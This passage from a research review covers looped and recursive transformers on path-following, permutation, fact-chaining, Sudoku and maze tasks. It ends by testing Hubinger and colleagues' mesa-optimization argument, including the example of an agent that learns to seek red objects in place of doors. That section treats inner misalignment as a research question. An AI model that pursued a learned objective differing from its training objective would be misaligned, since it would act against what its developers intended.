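| Learning rate | Looped, 4 × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with extra training signals at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not applicable | 2 of 5 |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be luck. If the two designs were equally good, five successes in ten runs would all come from the same design less than 1% of the time. The second row shows no real difference in reliability, but the looped network reached the solution sooner, after an average of 45,000 steps compared with 55,000 for the untied one. Over the three rates, the looped network succeeded in 11 of 15 runs and the untied one in 5. Looping made the task easier to learn across a range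 of settings, though the untied network could also learn it at the right setting.

The extra signals in the last row trained the network to predict the next token from its intermediate layers as well as its final one. They added no layers and no information about the intermediate vertices, but they let two seeds succeed at a rate where none had before.

Sesodia and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the depth, all at a learning rate of 0.001. At an effective depth of 32, blocks of 2, 4 and 8 layers succeeded in at least four of five seeds, while a block of 16 layers looped twice never did. At a depth of 16, blocks of 2 and 4 layers succeeded in two of five seeds, and a block of 8 layers looped twice succeeded in none. No network with an effective depth of 8 or less solved the task.

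Some minimum depth therefore seems necessary. On a ring of 16 vertices, a walk of more than eight hops has a shorter equivalent in the other direction, so the task needs at most eight sequential steps, plus some layers to read the edges. The doubling argument is hard to apply here because each token can attend only to earlier ones, and the edge that continues a path often comes later in the list.

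Another test used a ring of 32 vertices, where 15 hops actually take 15 steps, with three seeds per design and a learning rate of 0.0003. One looped seed learned walks of up to six hops, another learned only one hop, and the third learned none. All three seeds of the untied network learned one hop. This hints that looping helps with longer paths, but the evidence is weak because only one seed got past one hop. Neither design came close to solving the whole task.

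### Where the intermediate vertices appear

Since every walk has a known sequence of vertices, Sesodia and colleagues could look for each vertex inside the networks. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and hop, using the vector at the position just before the answer. To check that a probe was not just fitting noise, they subtracted from its accuracy the accuracy of a second probe trained on shuffled labels. They counted a vertex as readable if the difference was at least 0.5.

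The table shows the first layer, out of 32, at which each vertex of a four-hop walk became readable in one seed of each network.

| Network | First vertex | Second | Third | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, rate 0.001, extra signals | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| Untied, rate 0.001 (failed) | 27 | never | never | never |

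The looped network moves along the path gradually, in what the researchers call a staircase. The untied network that solved the task reveals almost nothing for 25 layers and then all four vertices within five layers. With extra signals at intermediate layers, it forms a staircase too, though a less regular one. An untied network can therefore hold the gradual solution, but ordinary training led it to a different one. (The probes read only one position, so the untied network might be doing useful work on the edge list in its earlier layers.)

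The number of hops per loop depends on how many loops the network has. On eight-hop walks, a 2-layer block with 16 loops took about one hop per loop in two of the three seeds examined and finished by the twelfth loop. An 8-layer block with four loops took several hops in each. In the third seed of the 2-layer network, a linear probe could not read most of the intermediate vertices at any loop, yet the network answered 99% of questions correctly, so a network can evidently solve the task without a hop-by-hop progression that a linear probe can find.

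At least one looped network, the one with 2 layers, also did not take an available shortcut. Going 12 hops forward around the ring leads to the same vertex as going four hops backward, but the probes found all 12 forward vertices in this network and only weak traces of the backward route.

### What copying the state adds

Information that a probe can read may not affect the answer. Sesodia and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. They ran the 4 × 8 network on two prompts with the same ring but different starts. After a given loop, they replaced the first run's state with the second's at the position just before the answer and at the answer's first digit, then ran the remaining loops.

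With six-hop walks, copying the state after the second loop produced the second prompt's answer at least 97% of the time in three of five seeds. In a fourth seed, copying worked fully only when done after the sixth loop. The fifth seed was unreliable even without copying. The copied state therefore controls where the walk ends.

It is less certain that the state contains only the current vertex and the number of hops left. If it did, copying it into a prompt with a different ring should make the network continue from that vertex along the new ring. This happened more often than chance in only one of five seeds, and in at most 19% of cases for that seed. The state presumably also contains information about the ring it came from.

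### Learning rates and failures of larger networks

The untied 32-layer network failed at a learning rate of 0.001 because that rate did not lead to a solution. The network had enough depth, and eight times as many parameters as the looped one. But its loss fell by less than 0.03 over the last 70,000 steps, so further training looked pointless, and anyone who had seen only these runs could easily have concluded that 32 untied layers cannot learn to follow a path.

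The same explanation could apply to any negative result about scale obtained with a single learning rate, including the size sweeps by Saparov and colleagues. Tuning the rate might or might not change their results.

The two designs also differed in ways that tuning the learning rate doesn't remove. Sesodia and colleagues started the looped network with some of its output weights at zero, so that each block initially passed its input through unchanged, while the untied networks started with ordinary random weights. Starting from zero can make deep networks more stable, so part of the gap at a learning rate of 0.001 may come from the starting weights rather than from looping. The looped network also received a signal indicating which loop it was on, but that mattered less, since the network still solved the task without it on three of four seeds.

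### Sharing only some of the weights

Weight sharing can also be partial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, fixed the effective depth at 12 and varied the number of distinct sets of weights from 1 (a fully looped network) to 12 (a fully untied one). As in Merrill and Sabharwal's test of depth, the networks had to track a series of reorderings, but with either four or five objects. The five-object version used only the 60 "even" reorderings, those that an even number of swaps can produce. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on series of 64 reorderings, twice the length of the longest series in training.

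| Sets of weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, equal width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| Four objects, equal parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Five objects, equal width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| Five objects, equal parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At equal width, the untied network does slightly better than the fully looped one, but at equal parameters it does worse. In the equal-parameter comparison, every network with three or more sets of weights also failed to learn the harder task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing weights is essential to learning that task. This seems too strong, because the untied networks in that comparison were also much narrower, and the fully looped network reached only 10%. Partial sharing gave the best score in every row. The experiment also used a single learning rate for each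 model size, so it is open to the same doubt as the ring experiment.

Zhang and colleagues give a clearer example of a failure that came from training. None of their looped networks learned to combine all 120 reorderings of five objects when training only progressed to longer sequences. When training began with an extended stage on combining just two reorderings, all ten seeds learned the full task. Without the second result, it would have been natural to blame the problem's difficulty, since in theory it is among the hardest of its kind.

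Size did help with the basic step, combining two of these reorderings. A network of width 256 learned it in 6,500 training steps, while one of width 128 had not learned it after 40,000. A larger network may therefore learn the individual steps of a procedure sooner, even if it is no better at chaining them together.

As in the ring experiment, the number of loops in training determined how many reorderings the network processed per loop. Networks with one loop per reordering learned to process one at a time, and networks with a quarter as many loops learned to process four. Whether a network found the procedure depended partly on the random seed, and on the 60 even reorderings only 8 of 22 seeds succeeded from random weights. Once a network had found the procedure, however, retraining it with fewer loops worked in all four attempts.

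### Combining facts stored in the weights

The ring and the reorderings appear in the prompt, where every layer can use them. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied facts that a network has to store in its weights, such as who performed a song and who that performer married. Looping helps here in a way that depth cannot. An untied network may store a fact in an early layer but need it in a later one, which has no access to the early layer's weights. A looped network runs through the same weights on every pass, so it can use any stored fact at any step.

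To test this, they trained networks on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with many two-step combinations of those facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of every training combination, then tested the networks on questions that combined two of these held-out facts. A 4-layer network run once answered none of the questions correctly. An 8-layer network with separate weights in each layer also answered none correctly, however long it trained. The 4-layer block looped twice, which has the same effective depth as the 8-layer network, did learn to answer them. With four loops, it learned in about 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 7,000 for two loops.

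The looped network first memorised its training examples. Much later, it began to answer questions that combined facts in new ways, but only for facts it had seen in other combinations. After mastering those, it could also combine facts it had never seen in any combination.

Kohli and colleagues tested longer chains using 200 entities and 10 relations. Each question gives a start entity and a list of relations to follow, and the network must name the entity at the end. Training began with questions of one and two hops. Each time accuracy on new questions reached 95%, they added questions with one more hop. They stopped when the network could no longer reach 95%.

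Networks trained with more loops generally learned longer chains. A network trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with seven learned up to 16. An eighth loop added nothing, so something other than effective depth limits learning at that point. Varying the number of loops randomly between two and eight during training worked better than any fixed number.

That variable-loop network needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but then learned each further hop, up to 19, in roughly 8,000 steps or fewer. After it had learned 20 hops, as few as 50 steps of training on 21-hop questions alone raised its accuracy on them above 90%. The hard part was apparently finding an operation it could repeat. A researcher who stopped after a million steps could have wrongly concluded that the network could learn only very short chains.

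Kohli and colleagues also trained untied networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers. These learned longer chains than a 4-layer network run once, but shorter ones than looped networks of the same effective depth. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because every network in the study trained at a learning rate of 0.0001. The looped networks normally began with some weights at zero. When the researchers used ordinary random values instead, the behavior of the same five-loop network varied widely across five seeds. This sensitivity to starting weights makes the unequal starting weights in the ring experiment more of a concern.

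Extra loops after training let some networks follow chains longer than any they had trained on, but only if those networks had trained with more than four loops. When all the networks trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the network trained with six loops reached 14 hops and the one trained with eight reached 19. Too many extra loops lowered accuracy, as with some of the maze solvers. Enlarging the repeated block from 4 layers to 6 or 8 did not consistently help the networks follow longer chains than those in training.

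In an earlier version of the experiment, networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. The researchers swapped parts of the internal state between questions and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations in the list. Many starting points in that dataset led to the same end, so the network could usually guess the answer without following the chain. They rebuilt the data so that different starting points always led to different ends, which removed the shortcut and most of the apparent range.

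### From one path to many

None of these path-following tasks involves a choice, because each vertex of the ring has one outgoing edge and the list of relations fixes every hop in advance. Success on them is therefore necessary but not sufficient for search. A network must be able to follow one path for several steps to work out where a candidate plan leads, but to search it must also keep several candidates, compare them and select one.

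*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tests looping on a task closer to search, in which a looped transformer decides whether a path connects two vertices of a graph. Its accuracy stays at chance until the number of loops matches the distance between the vertices, then rises abruptly. It also handles longer distances than those in training, which untied networks barely do. But the design restricts attention to neighbouring vertices, so the network only has to learn what information to pass between them, not how to read the edges or which vertices to visit next.

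In that task, scoring the answer after every loop made networks of width 256 or more worse at longer distances. Chen suggests that such scoring encourages shortcuts, which is plausible because the network has to answer before the relevant information can arrive. Extra signals had helped the untied network on the ring, but that improvement was measured on the training distances. Such signals may make a task easier to learn but the learned procedure less general.

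Scaling laws for looped language models add little about search so far. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models, all with an effective depth of 20, and fitted this formula for the loss:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once per pass, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of loops and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, a block looped r times would be worth as much as r separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the repetitions would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes through one block are worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed about as well as an untied model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an untied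 model with a billion.

The learning rate is unlikely to explain this gap, because Schwethelm and colleagues found that the same rate worked best for every design. Connecting the loops differently narrowed the gap, raising φ to 0.65. However, the formula predicts average loss on text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge. The looped and untied models showed no consistent difference on mathematical word problems and the reasoning primitives, where Saunshi and colleagues had found advantages for looping.

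## Small recursive networks on Sudoku and maze puzzles

Unlike the path-following tasks, Sudoku involves alternatives. Each blank cell could hold several digits, but only one combination fits. In 2025, two small looped networks solved difficult Sudoku puzzles and large mazes after training on only about 1,000 examples of each, and the smaller network did better. Researchers have since tried to find out why, and whether either network searches.

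### How the two models work

Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million parameters, mostly in two transformers of four layers each. For every cell of a puzzle it keeps two vectors, a low-level and a high-level state, and it reads its answer from the high-level state. The low-level transformer runs twice, using the puzzle and both states, and then the high-level transformer runs once. Each round goes through this sequence twice, so it applies 6 × 4 = 24 layers.

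At the end of each round, the network outputs a complete answer, and training adjusts the weights according to its errors. The next round starts from the final states of the previous one, so it can improve on the previous answer. This method, called deep supervision, continues for up to 16 rounds, or 384 layers. HRM also learns when to stop, and uses fewer than two rounds per Sudoku puzzle on average in training, though it runs all 16 in tests.

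Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two transformers with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It still has two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau gives them a simpler interpretation: y holds the current answer, and z is a latent state that serves as working memory. If x is the puzzle and f the network, one cycle is:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

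The same network does both jobs, and the presence or absence of x indicates which one to do. Each round has three cycles, so it applies 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and 16 rounds apply 672 layers.

During training, HRM backpropagates through only the last two of the six steps in a round, on the assumption that the states have almost stopped changing by then. TRM backpropagates through all seven steps of the last cycle, without relying on this assumption.

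### Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

Sudoku-Extreme consists of 9 × 9 puzzles with the highest difficulty rating for human solvers. The standard version has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. Researchers add 1,000 altered copies of each training puzzle, made by changes that keep the puzzle valid, such as swapping all the 3s and 7s.

Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, with shortest paths longer than 110 steps. The copies of each maze are rotations and reflections. On both tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every cell matches the stored solution.

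| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, single pass | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM with fixed mixing | 5 million (19 million for mazes) | 87.4% | 0.0% |

The last version replaces attention with a learned table that always mixes information between cells in the same way. It gets TRM's best Sudoku score but solves none of the mazes. Fixed mixing presumably suits Sudoku because the same cells constrain one another in every puzzle, whereas the walls differ from maze to maze.

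### Fewer layers, more recursion

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version | Layers applied per round | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TRM | 42 | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 42 | 10 million | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights over training | 42 | 5 million | 79.9% |
| Four layers, three updates of z per cycle | 48 | 10 million | 79.5% |
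| Two cycles, two updates of z in each | 12 | 5 million | 73.7% |
| Training traced through the last two steps only | 42 | 5 million | 56.5% |

The two-layer network was almost 8 percentage points more accurate than the four-layer network, although the four-layer network had twice as many parameters and slightly more effective depth. In a separate sweep over the amount of recursion, accuracy rose from 81.9% with 20 layer applications per round to 87.4% with 42, then fell to 84.2% with 72.

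Restoring HRM's training shortcut caused the largest drop and left TRM barely ahead of HRM. The shortcut does not change which computations the network can represent, so most of the gap between the two models may come from training rather than their structure.

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion beats a larger, deeper network because it overfits less, but offers no theory for this. The explanation is plausible, since the networks train on only 1,000 distinct puzzles. If it is correct, these results would be weak evidence about whether larger networks learn better procedures when data are plentiful.

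### Recursion and repeated supervision

TRM's accuracy depends on the loops within each round, the supervision after each round and the altered copies of the training puzzles. The table shows that cutting the loops from 42 layers per round to 12 lowered Sudoku accuracy by almost 14 points, with the supervision unchanged.

The loops within each round mattered less for HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. In that analysis, adding the loops raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while repeated supervision raised it from 19% to 39%. However, a network with only one round also applies far fewer layers, so the second comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision.

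Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with four networks of similar size. Two were single-state recurrent transformers that ran for 16 rounds. The other two were a plain transformer and a GRU, an older recurrent design that reads the puzzle once, cell by cell. The table shows each network's best result on 500 test puzzles at any point during training.

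| Network | Rounds | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent transformer | 16 | 27 million | 51.4% |
| Universal transformer | 16 | 28 million | 48.4% |
| Plain transformer | 1 | 27 million | 0.4% |
| GRU | 1 | 25 million | 0.0% |

The recurrent transformer slightly outperformed the published HRM, so HRM's two-level hierarchy does not seem to explain its performance. Rodrigues and Kang also conclude that recurrence, not parameter count, drives performance on Sudoku. But the plain transformer applied eight layers, while the recurrent one applied 128, with supervision after every eight. A fair test of recurrence would need an untied network of equal depth, like the one in the ring experiments. The recurrent transformer's scores were also unstable, and two epochs after its best result it solved only 25.4% of the puzzles.

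Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, came closer to separating recursion from supervision. Their network has a single state and a small pool of layers, usually two, and it applies one of them at random at each step. On Maze-Hard, they trained it without repeated supervision, comparing its answer with the solution only after 16 steps. It solved 82.9% of the mazes, and 87.1% when they ran it for 24 steps. Recursion alone was therefore enough for most of the mazes, but not for Sudoku-Extreme, where the network, again trained without repeated supervision, memorised the training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

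Repeated supervision can also help in training without being needed at test time. On ARC-AGI-1, Mohamud and Ravanelli trained a network with up to 32 rounds. When tested, it scored 47.4% with 32 rounds and 45.8% with two.

### Altered copies and more puzzles

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a problem with the rotated and reflected mazes. A maze can have several equally short paths, and the program that created the dataset always chose between them by the same rule. When TRM's code rotates a maze, it also rotates the stored path, which may no longer be the one that rule would give. TRM solved 84.6% of test mazes without rotated or reflected copies and 11.7% with the faulty copies. After Glass and colleagues recomputed the paths, TRM solved 94.5%.

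Correct copies therefore added about 10 points, more than the gap between many competing designs. The published TRM score of 85.3% is very close to the score without copies, so the original network may not have trained on the faulty copies.

Maze-Hard partly measures whether a network has learned the dataset's rule for choosing among equally short paths. The HRM that Rodrigues and Kang studied drew a valid path from start to goal in about 92% of mazes, compared with its published exact score of 74.5%. The valid paths that did not match the dataset's solution could be equally short or slightly longer.

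The number of distinct Sudoku puzzles matters even more. Glass and colleagues trained several rival designs on the standard 1,000 puzzles and their copies. The Recursive Stem Model solved every training puzzle but at most about 20% of new ones. Its published score is 97.5%, but that version was trained on 3.8 million distinct puzzles and used extra recursion at test time. Another design scored 73.6% with 1,000 puzzles, compared with its published 96.6% with 5,000.

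These results and TRM's training curve both support the overfitting explanation. In Glass and colleagues' runs, TRM's accuracy on new Sudoku puzzles peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3% on average, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising.

Overfitting cannot explain the whole benefit of recursion, though. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the full set of Sudoku puzzles, without adding altered copies. Their 13.6-million-parameter recursive network solved 98.4% of test puzzles, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer solved 18.3%. Memorisation should be a much smaller problem with that much data, so the recursive network's extra depth probably matters in its own right. The recursive network also uses 96 times as much computation per answer.

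### One state or two

Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2025 experiments suggested that a network needs separate states for its answer and its working memory, but two of the 2026 studies found that one state is enough. In the 2025 experiments, TRM's accuracy was 87.4% with both states, 71.9% with only one, and 77.6% with the working memory split into several parts.

Mohamud and Ravanelli's single-state network reached 87.2%, almost the same as their own TRM run, which used the same number of parameters and layer applications. Running each round for 32 steps instead of the 21 used in training raised this to 89.2%. Applying TRM's two layers in random order while keeping both states also gave 89.2%.

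Glass and colleagues got even better results from one state by making parts of it change slowly. Their update is

s ← (1 − a)s + a f(s + x)

where a differs between the entries of the state (the network first rescales s to a standard size). An entry with a = 1 keeps only the latest output of the network, while an entry with a = 1/49 averages over many outputs. The network reads its answer only from the slower half of the entries. During training, the speeds also vary slightly from puzzle to puzzle.

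This network has as many parameters as TRM and applies as many layers. Its mean score on Sudoku-Extreme over two seeds was 91.2% at the end of training. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. When every entry changed at the same intermediate speed, it solved 81.9% of new puzzles. On Maze-Hard, it and TRM had similar best scores, 94.2% and 94.5%, when both used the corrected copies.

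The conflict largely disappears if the second state mainly prevents overfitting, because slow averages can do this instead, and perhaps a random order of layers can too. The two states would then not be evidence that the network separates reasoning from answering.

Because the order is random, the network cannot depend on a fixed sequence of steps the way the path-merging transformers seemed to. Each layer has to make a useful change to whatever state it receives.

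### Block size, gradients and batches

Shakhvalieva and colleagues also varied individual parts of their recursive network. Doubling the repeated block from four layers to eight, widening it, or adding attention heads did not consistently improve results. Using separate networks for the two states, with the same total number of parameters, helped slightly on some tasks and hurt on others.

How far back training traced errors mattered much more. The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles that show an expression's numbers and final value but hide its operators. Seven hidden operators give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. The network trained on values up to 101, then was tested on values from 102 to 201. It always ran four cycles per round, and the researchers varied how many of those cycles training traced errors back through.

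| Cycles traced | Values up to 101 | Values from 102 to 201 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 59.9% |

The shortest setting did worst on larger values, though it would have looked best in a test on familiar values alone. Each row comes from a single seed, and the irregular pattern in the last column suggests that chance affected the results. Still, the results again show that the same network can learn either a narrow rule or a more general one, depending on its training.

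Batch size made a large difference on the Game of Life, a task in which the network applies a fixed rule to a grid of cells several times. With batches of 8,192 examples, the network solved 63.2% of problems outside its training range. When the researchers instead added up the gradients from four batches of 2,048, it solved 37.7%. The two methods should normally produce almost the same weight updates, so a detail of the training code may have caused the difference.

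Extra rounds at test time helped most on arithmetic and Sudoku. Glass and colleagues also saw a gain on Sudoku, where their network's accuracy rose from 91.2% with the usual 16 rounds to 96.7% with 64. Unlike the early maze solvers, it did not become less accurate with extra rounds within that range.

### Solving Sudoku without comparing alternatives

A network can solve many Sudoku puzzles by constraint propagation, which fills in a digit only when the rules leave no other choice. Suppose a row lacks only a 4 and a 9, and the column through one of its blank cells already contains a 4. That cell must be 9, so the other must be 4. Each new digit can determine other cells, so a network that repeats this step may complete the grid without trying a wrong digit.

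The simplest deduction rules are not always enough to solve a hard Sudoku. A conventional program then guesses a digit and continues, and if it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another. This is search, but more elaborate deductions can sometimes replace it. High accuracy on extreme puzzles therefore does not show that a network searches, especially when it has trained on altered copies of equally hard puzzles.

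Rodrigues and Kang argue that HRM gradually refines one solution while taking the constraints into account. On Sudoku, the high-level state carries that solution. Setting the state to zero in the first round lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points, and doing so in the last round lowered it by 26. Replacing the state with one from another puzzle pushed the answer towards that puzzle's solution.

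The evidence that HRM uses the constraints is weaker. Simple probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke a rule in its row, column or box. But removing the information the probes relied on affected the answer no more than removing random directions in the state. The network evidently represents the conflicts, though it may not use them in the form the probes detected.

### Sudden solutions and false ones

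Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, reach a different conclusion about HRM. Averaged over many puzzles, the model's error falls smoothly from round to round. On individual puzzles, though, it usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many rounds, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never gets there. Ren and Liu therefore describe HRM as guessing rather than reasoning.

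The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most of Rodrigues and Kang's results are averages, which would improve gradually even if individual puzzles were solved suddenly in different rounds. Their own plots also show that the state settles on puzzles HRM solves but keeps changing on many it fails to solve.

Ren and Liu found that HRM can settle on a wrong answer. In one example, the network's state had two stable points, one for the correct solution and one for a false one, and it moved towards whichever was closer to its starting point. Sometimes the network left the false solution after several rounds and found the correct one almost immediately, but in other puzzles it never left it.

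To see what attracts the network to a false solution, they counted the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box:

E = Σ max(count − 1, 0)

A valid grid has E = 0. In their example, the false solution had fewer conflicts than the states around it. Moving from it towards the correct solution first increased E slightly, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at the false solution.

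This resembles local search, which starts with a complete answer and keeps changing it to reduce the number of errors. If HRM works this way, it goes through candidate grids one after another, which is closer to search than constraint propagation is. But Ren and Liu caution that it is premature to say HRM minimises the number of errors, and no one has found a step that compares a new grid with an old one.

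Leaving a false solution is the closest thing to backtracking in these experiments. A backtracking program returns to an earlier position and changes a particular assumption, whereas HRM's state jumps suddenly, and what triggers the jump is unknown.

HRM's mistakes on easy puzzles are stronger evidence that it had not learned a general Sudoku procedure. It sometimes failed when only one cell was blank. On very simple puzzles, after finding the correct answer, it kept that answer only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original network had apparently learned a procedure that worked only from starting positions like those in its training data.

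### Routes through the mazes

On mazes, by contrast, Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM drew a valid path 24.7% of the time after the first round, 88.7% after the second and about 93% by the end. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports the same contrast for HRM and TRM, with large early changes in mazes and more gradual ones in Sudoku.

Two rounds of HRM apply 48 layers, but the shortest path has at least 110 steps, so the network cannot be following the route from a single end at one square per layer. Attention lets it combine distant parts of the maze, as in the doubling argument, where seven merges would cover 128 steps. It could also extend many pieces of the route at the same time.

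These mazes test search better than the loop-free mazes that earlier recurrent networks solved. They can contain several shortest paths, so filling dead ends would not always leave a single route. A network that matches the stored path in about 94% of them must somehow favour shorter routes over longer ones. That would count as search on the broad definition that includes breadth-first search, but none of these experiments has identified how the networks choose routes.

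### Many attempts and a programmed choice

A network solves many more puzzles when it gets several attempts at each. Ren and Liu ran HRM on versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, using ten sets of weights saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote. Combined with training on the partly solved puzzles, this raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 96.9%.

Relabelling a puzzle does not change its logic, so a network that had fully learned the rules should give equivalent answers for every relabelled version. The gain from relabelling shows that HRM's success depends partly on arbitrary details. This is still consistent with some search, because ordinary local search also benefits from restarting from different points.

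Mohamud and Ravanelli used a more selective method called PTRM. It runs a network 100 times with random noise added to its state, then picks the answer the network scores as most likely to be correct. On 1,000 puzzles, this raised accuracy from 87.2% to 98.4% for TRM and from 87.2% to 99.5% for their own network.

PTRM generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses one, so the combined system does search. The network supplies the candidates and has learned to evaluate them, but people wrote the program that makes 100 attempts and keeps the best.

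## What the results imply for arguments about mesa-optimization

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a mesa-optimizer even if nobody intended it to. They reasoned from theory and gave no concrete examples, because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The experiments on graphs, mazes and puzzles now test parts of that argument.

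### The argument and its premises

The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Varied tasks reward search. If almost every problem is new, working out an answer on the spot beats applying stored heuristics.
2. Search is compact. A method for finding good behaviour takes less space to describe than the behaviour itself.
3. Training favours compact solutions.
4. A large or flexible enough network can hold a search procedure, and extra capacity makes it more likely that training will find one.
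5. The objective that the search uses may differ from the training objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate compactness with a single long maze. A general method for finding a path through any maze is shorter to describe than a list of every turn in this one. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver from just one maze.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards heading for doors and heading for red things equally, so the agent could learn either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

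A toy model supports the claim about varied tasks. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment has N situations that each need a different policy. A network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits of training, and the remaining bits go into heuristics spread over all N situations. The total for each situation is

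(P − f(x)) / N + x

The x term is not divided by N because the network can direct all its search at its current situation. The total is highest where f′(x) = N, so training should keep adding search until one more bit of search would take N bits of training's optimization.

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 10 situations, the best x is 0.5, and search supplies half a bit of the roughly 100 bits of optimization in each situation. With 100 situations, it supplies 5 of 12.5 bits. With 200, it supplies all 10.

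The model takes f as given, but most of the experiments provide evidence about f. If training cannot find a search procedure within its budget, it will produce heuristics instead, no matter how varied the tasks are.

### Conditions that favour or discourage search

Hubinger and colleagues describe several features of networks and training that should affect whether mesa-optimization arises. The table lists these features alongside the closest experimental results, most of which measure performance rather than search itself.

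| Condition | Expected effect on mesa-optimization | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Training can reach search by fairly steady improvement | Required | Small curriculum steps worked, while large ones stalled |
| More model capacity | More likely | No visible benefit in the 2024 graph sweeps, but a benefit in pretrained Pythia models |
| Weight sharing and other pressure towards simplicity | More likely | Looped networks learned to follow paths at more learning rates than untied ones |
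| Pressure to use little computation | Less likely | Extra thinking steps helped Sokoban agents |
| Memory that lasts between steps | More likely | A Sokoban agent with memory beat a larger one without it |
| Search built in by hand | Less likely | A chess network made for use with a search program still showed look-ahead |

Mesa-optimization should also be less likely on narrow tasks and more likely on tasks that involve predicting people, because people plan, and a network that can model planning might reuse the same machinery for its own planning. None of the maze, graph or puzzle experiments tests the idea about predicting people.

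### Variety is not enough

The graph experiments support the claim that varied tasks favour search, but only when no simple rule works across most of the problems. Every generator that Saparov and colleagues used produced a practically endless supply of new graphs, yet the network trained on naive graphs learned a shallow method because so few of those graphs required anything deeper. Networks trained on many different mazes without loops also learned a simple rule, close to dead-end filling. The toy model excludes such rules by assuming that every situation needs a completely different policy.

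In the experiments with one fixed graph or maze, the networks apparently learned coordinates or distances that made search unnecessary. This fits poorly with the single-maze illustration, in which a network could store the map and search it.

The evidence from chess is also mixed. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain reinforcement-learning network that was good at chess would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. Feed-forward transformers have since reached grandmaster level in fast games. Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead in one such family of networks, but nobody has found a tree search in any of them.

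### Capacity and reachability

The size sweeps weaken the inference from "a network can represent search" to "training will find it". In the 2024 experiments on graph search, the networks had enough capacity, but training still failed more often as the graphs grew. Making the networks wider did not visibly help.

Hubinger and colleagues had warned that much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all, which would leave training with no gradual path to it. The long plateau in the graph experiments looks like an example of this. A network that had learned to name a neighbour of the start node gained little from a partial search that could not yet identify the right one.

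A curriculum can help a network learn search by rewarding each small extension of it. The same network may therefore learn search or fail to, depending on the order of its training problems. Extra capacity helps only when training can reach search through gradual steps and the capacity makes those steps easier to learn, so "larger models are more likely to become mesa-optimizers" is a poor summary of the argument, even if its premises are true.

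### Shared weights and small agents

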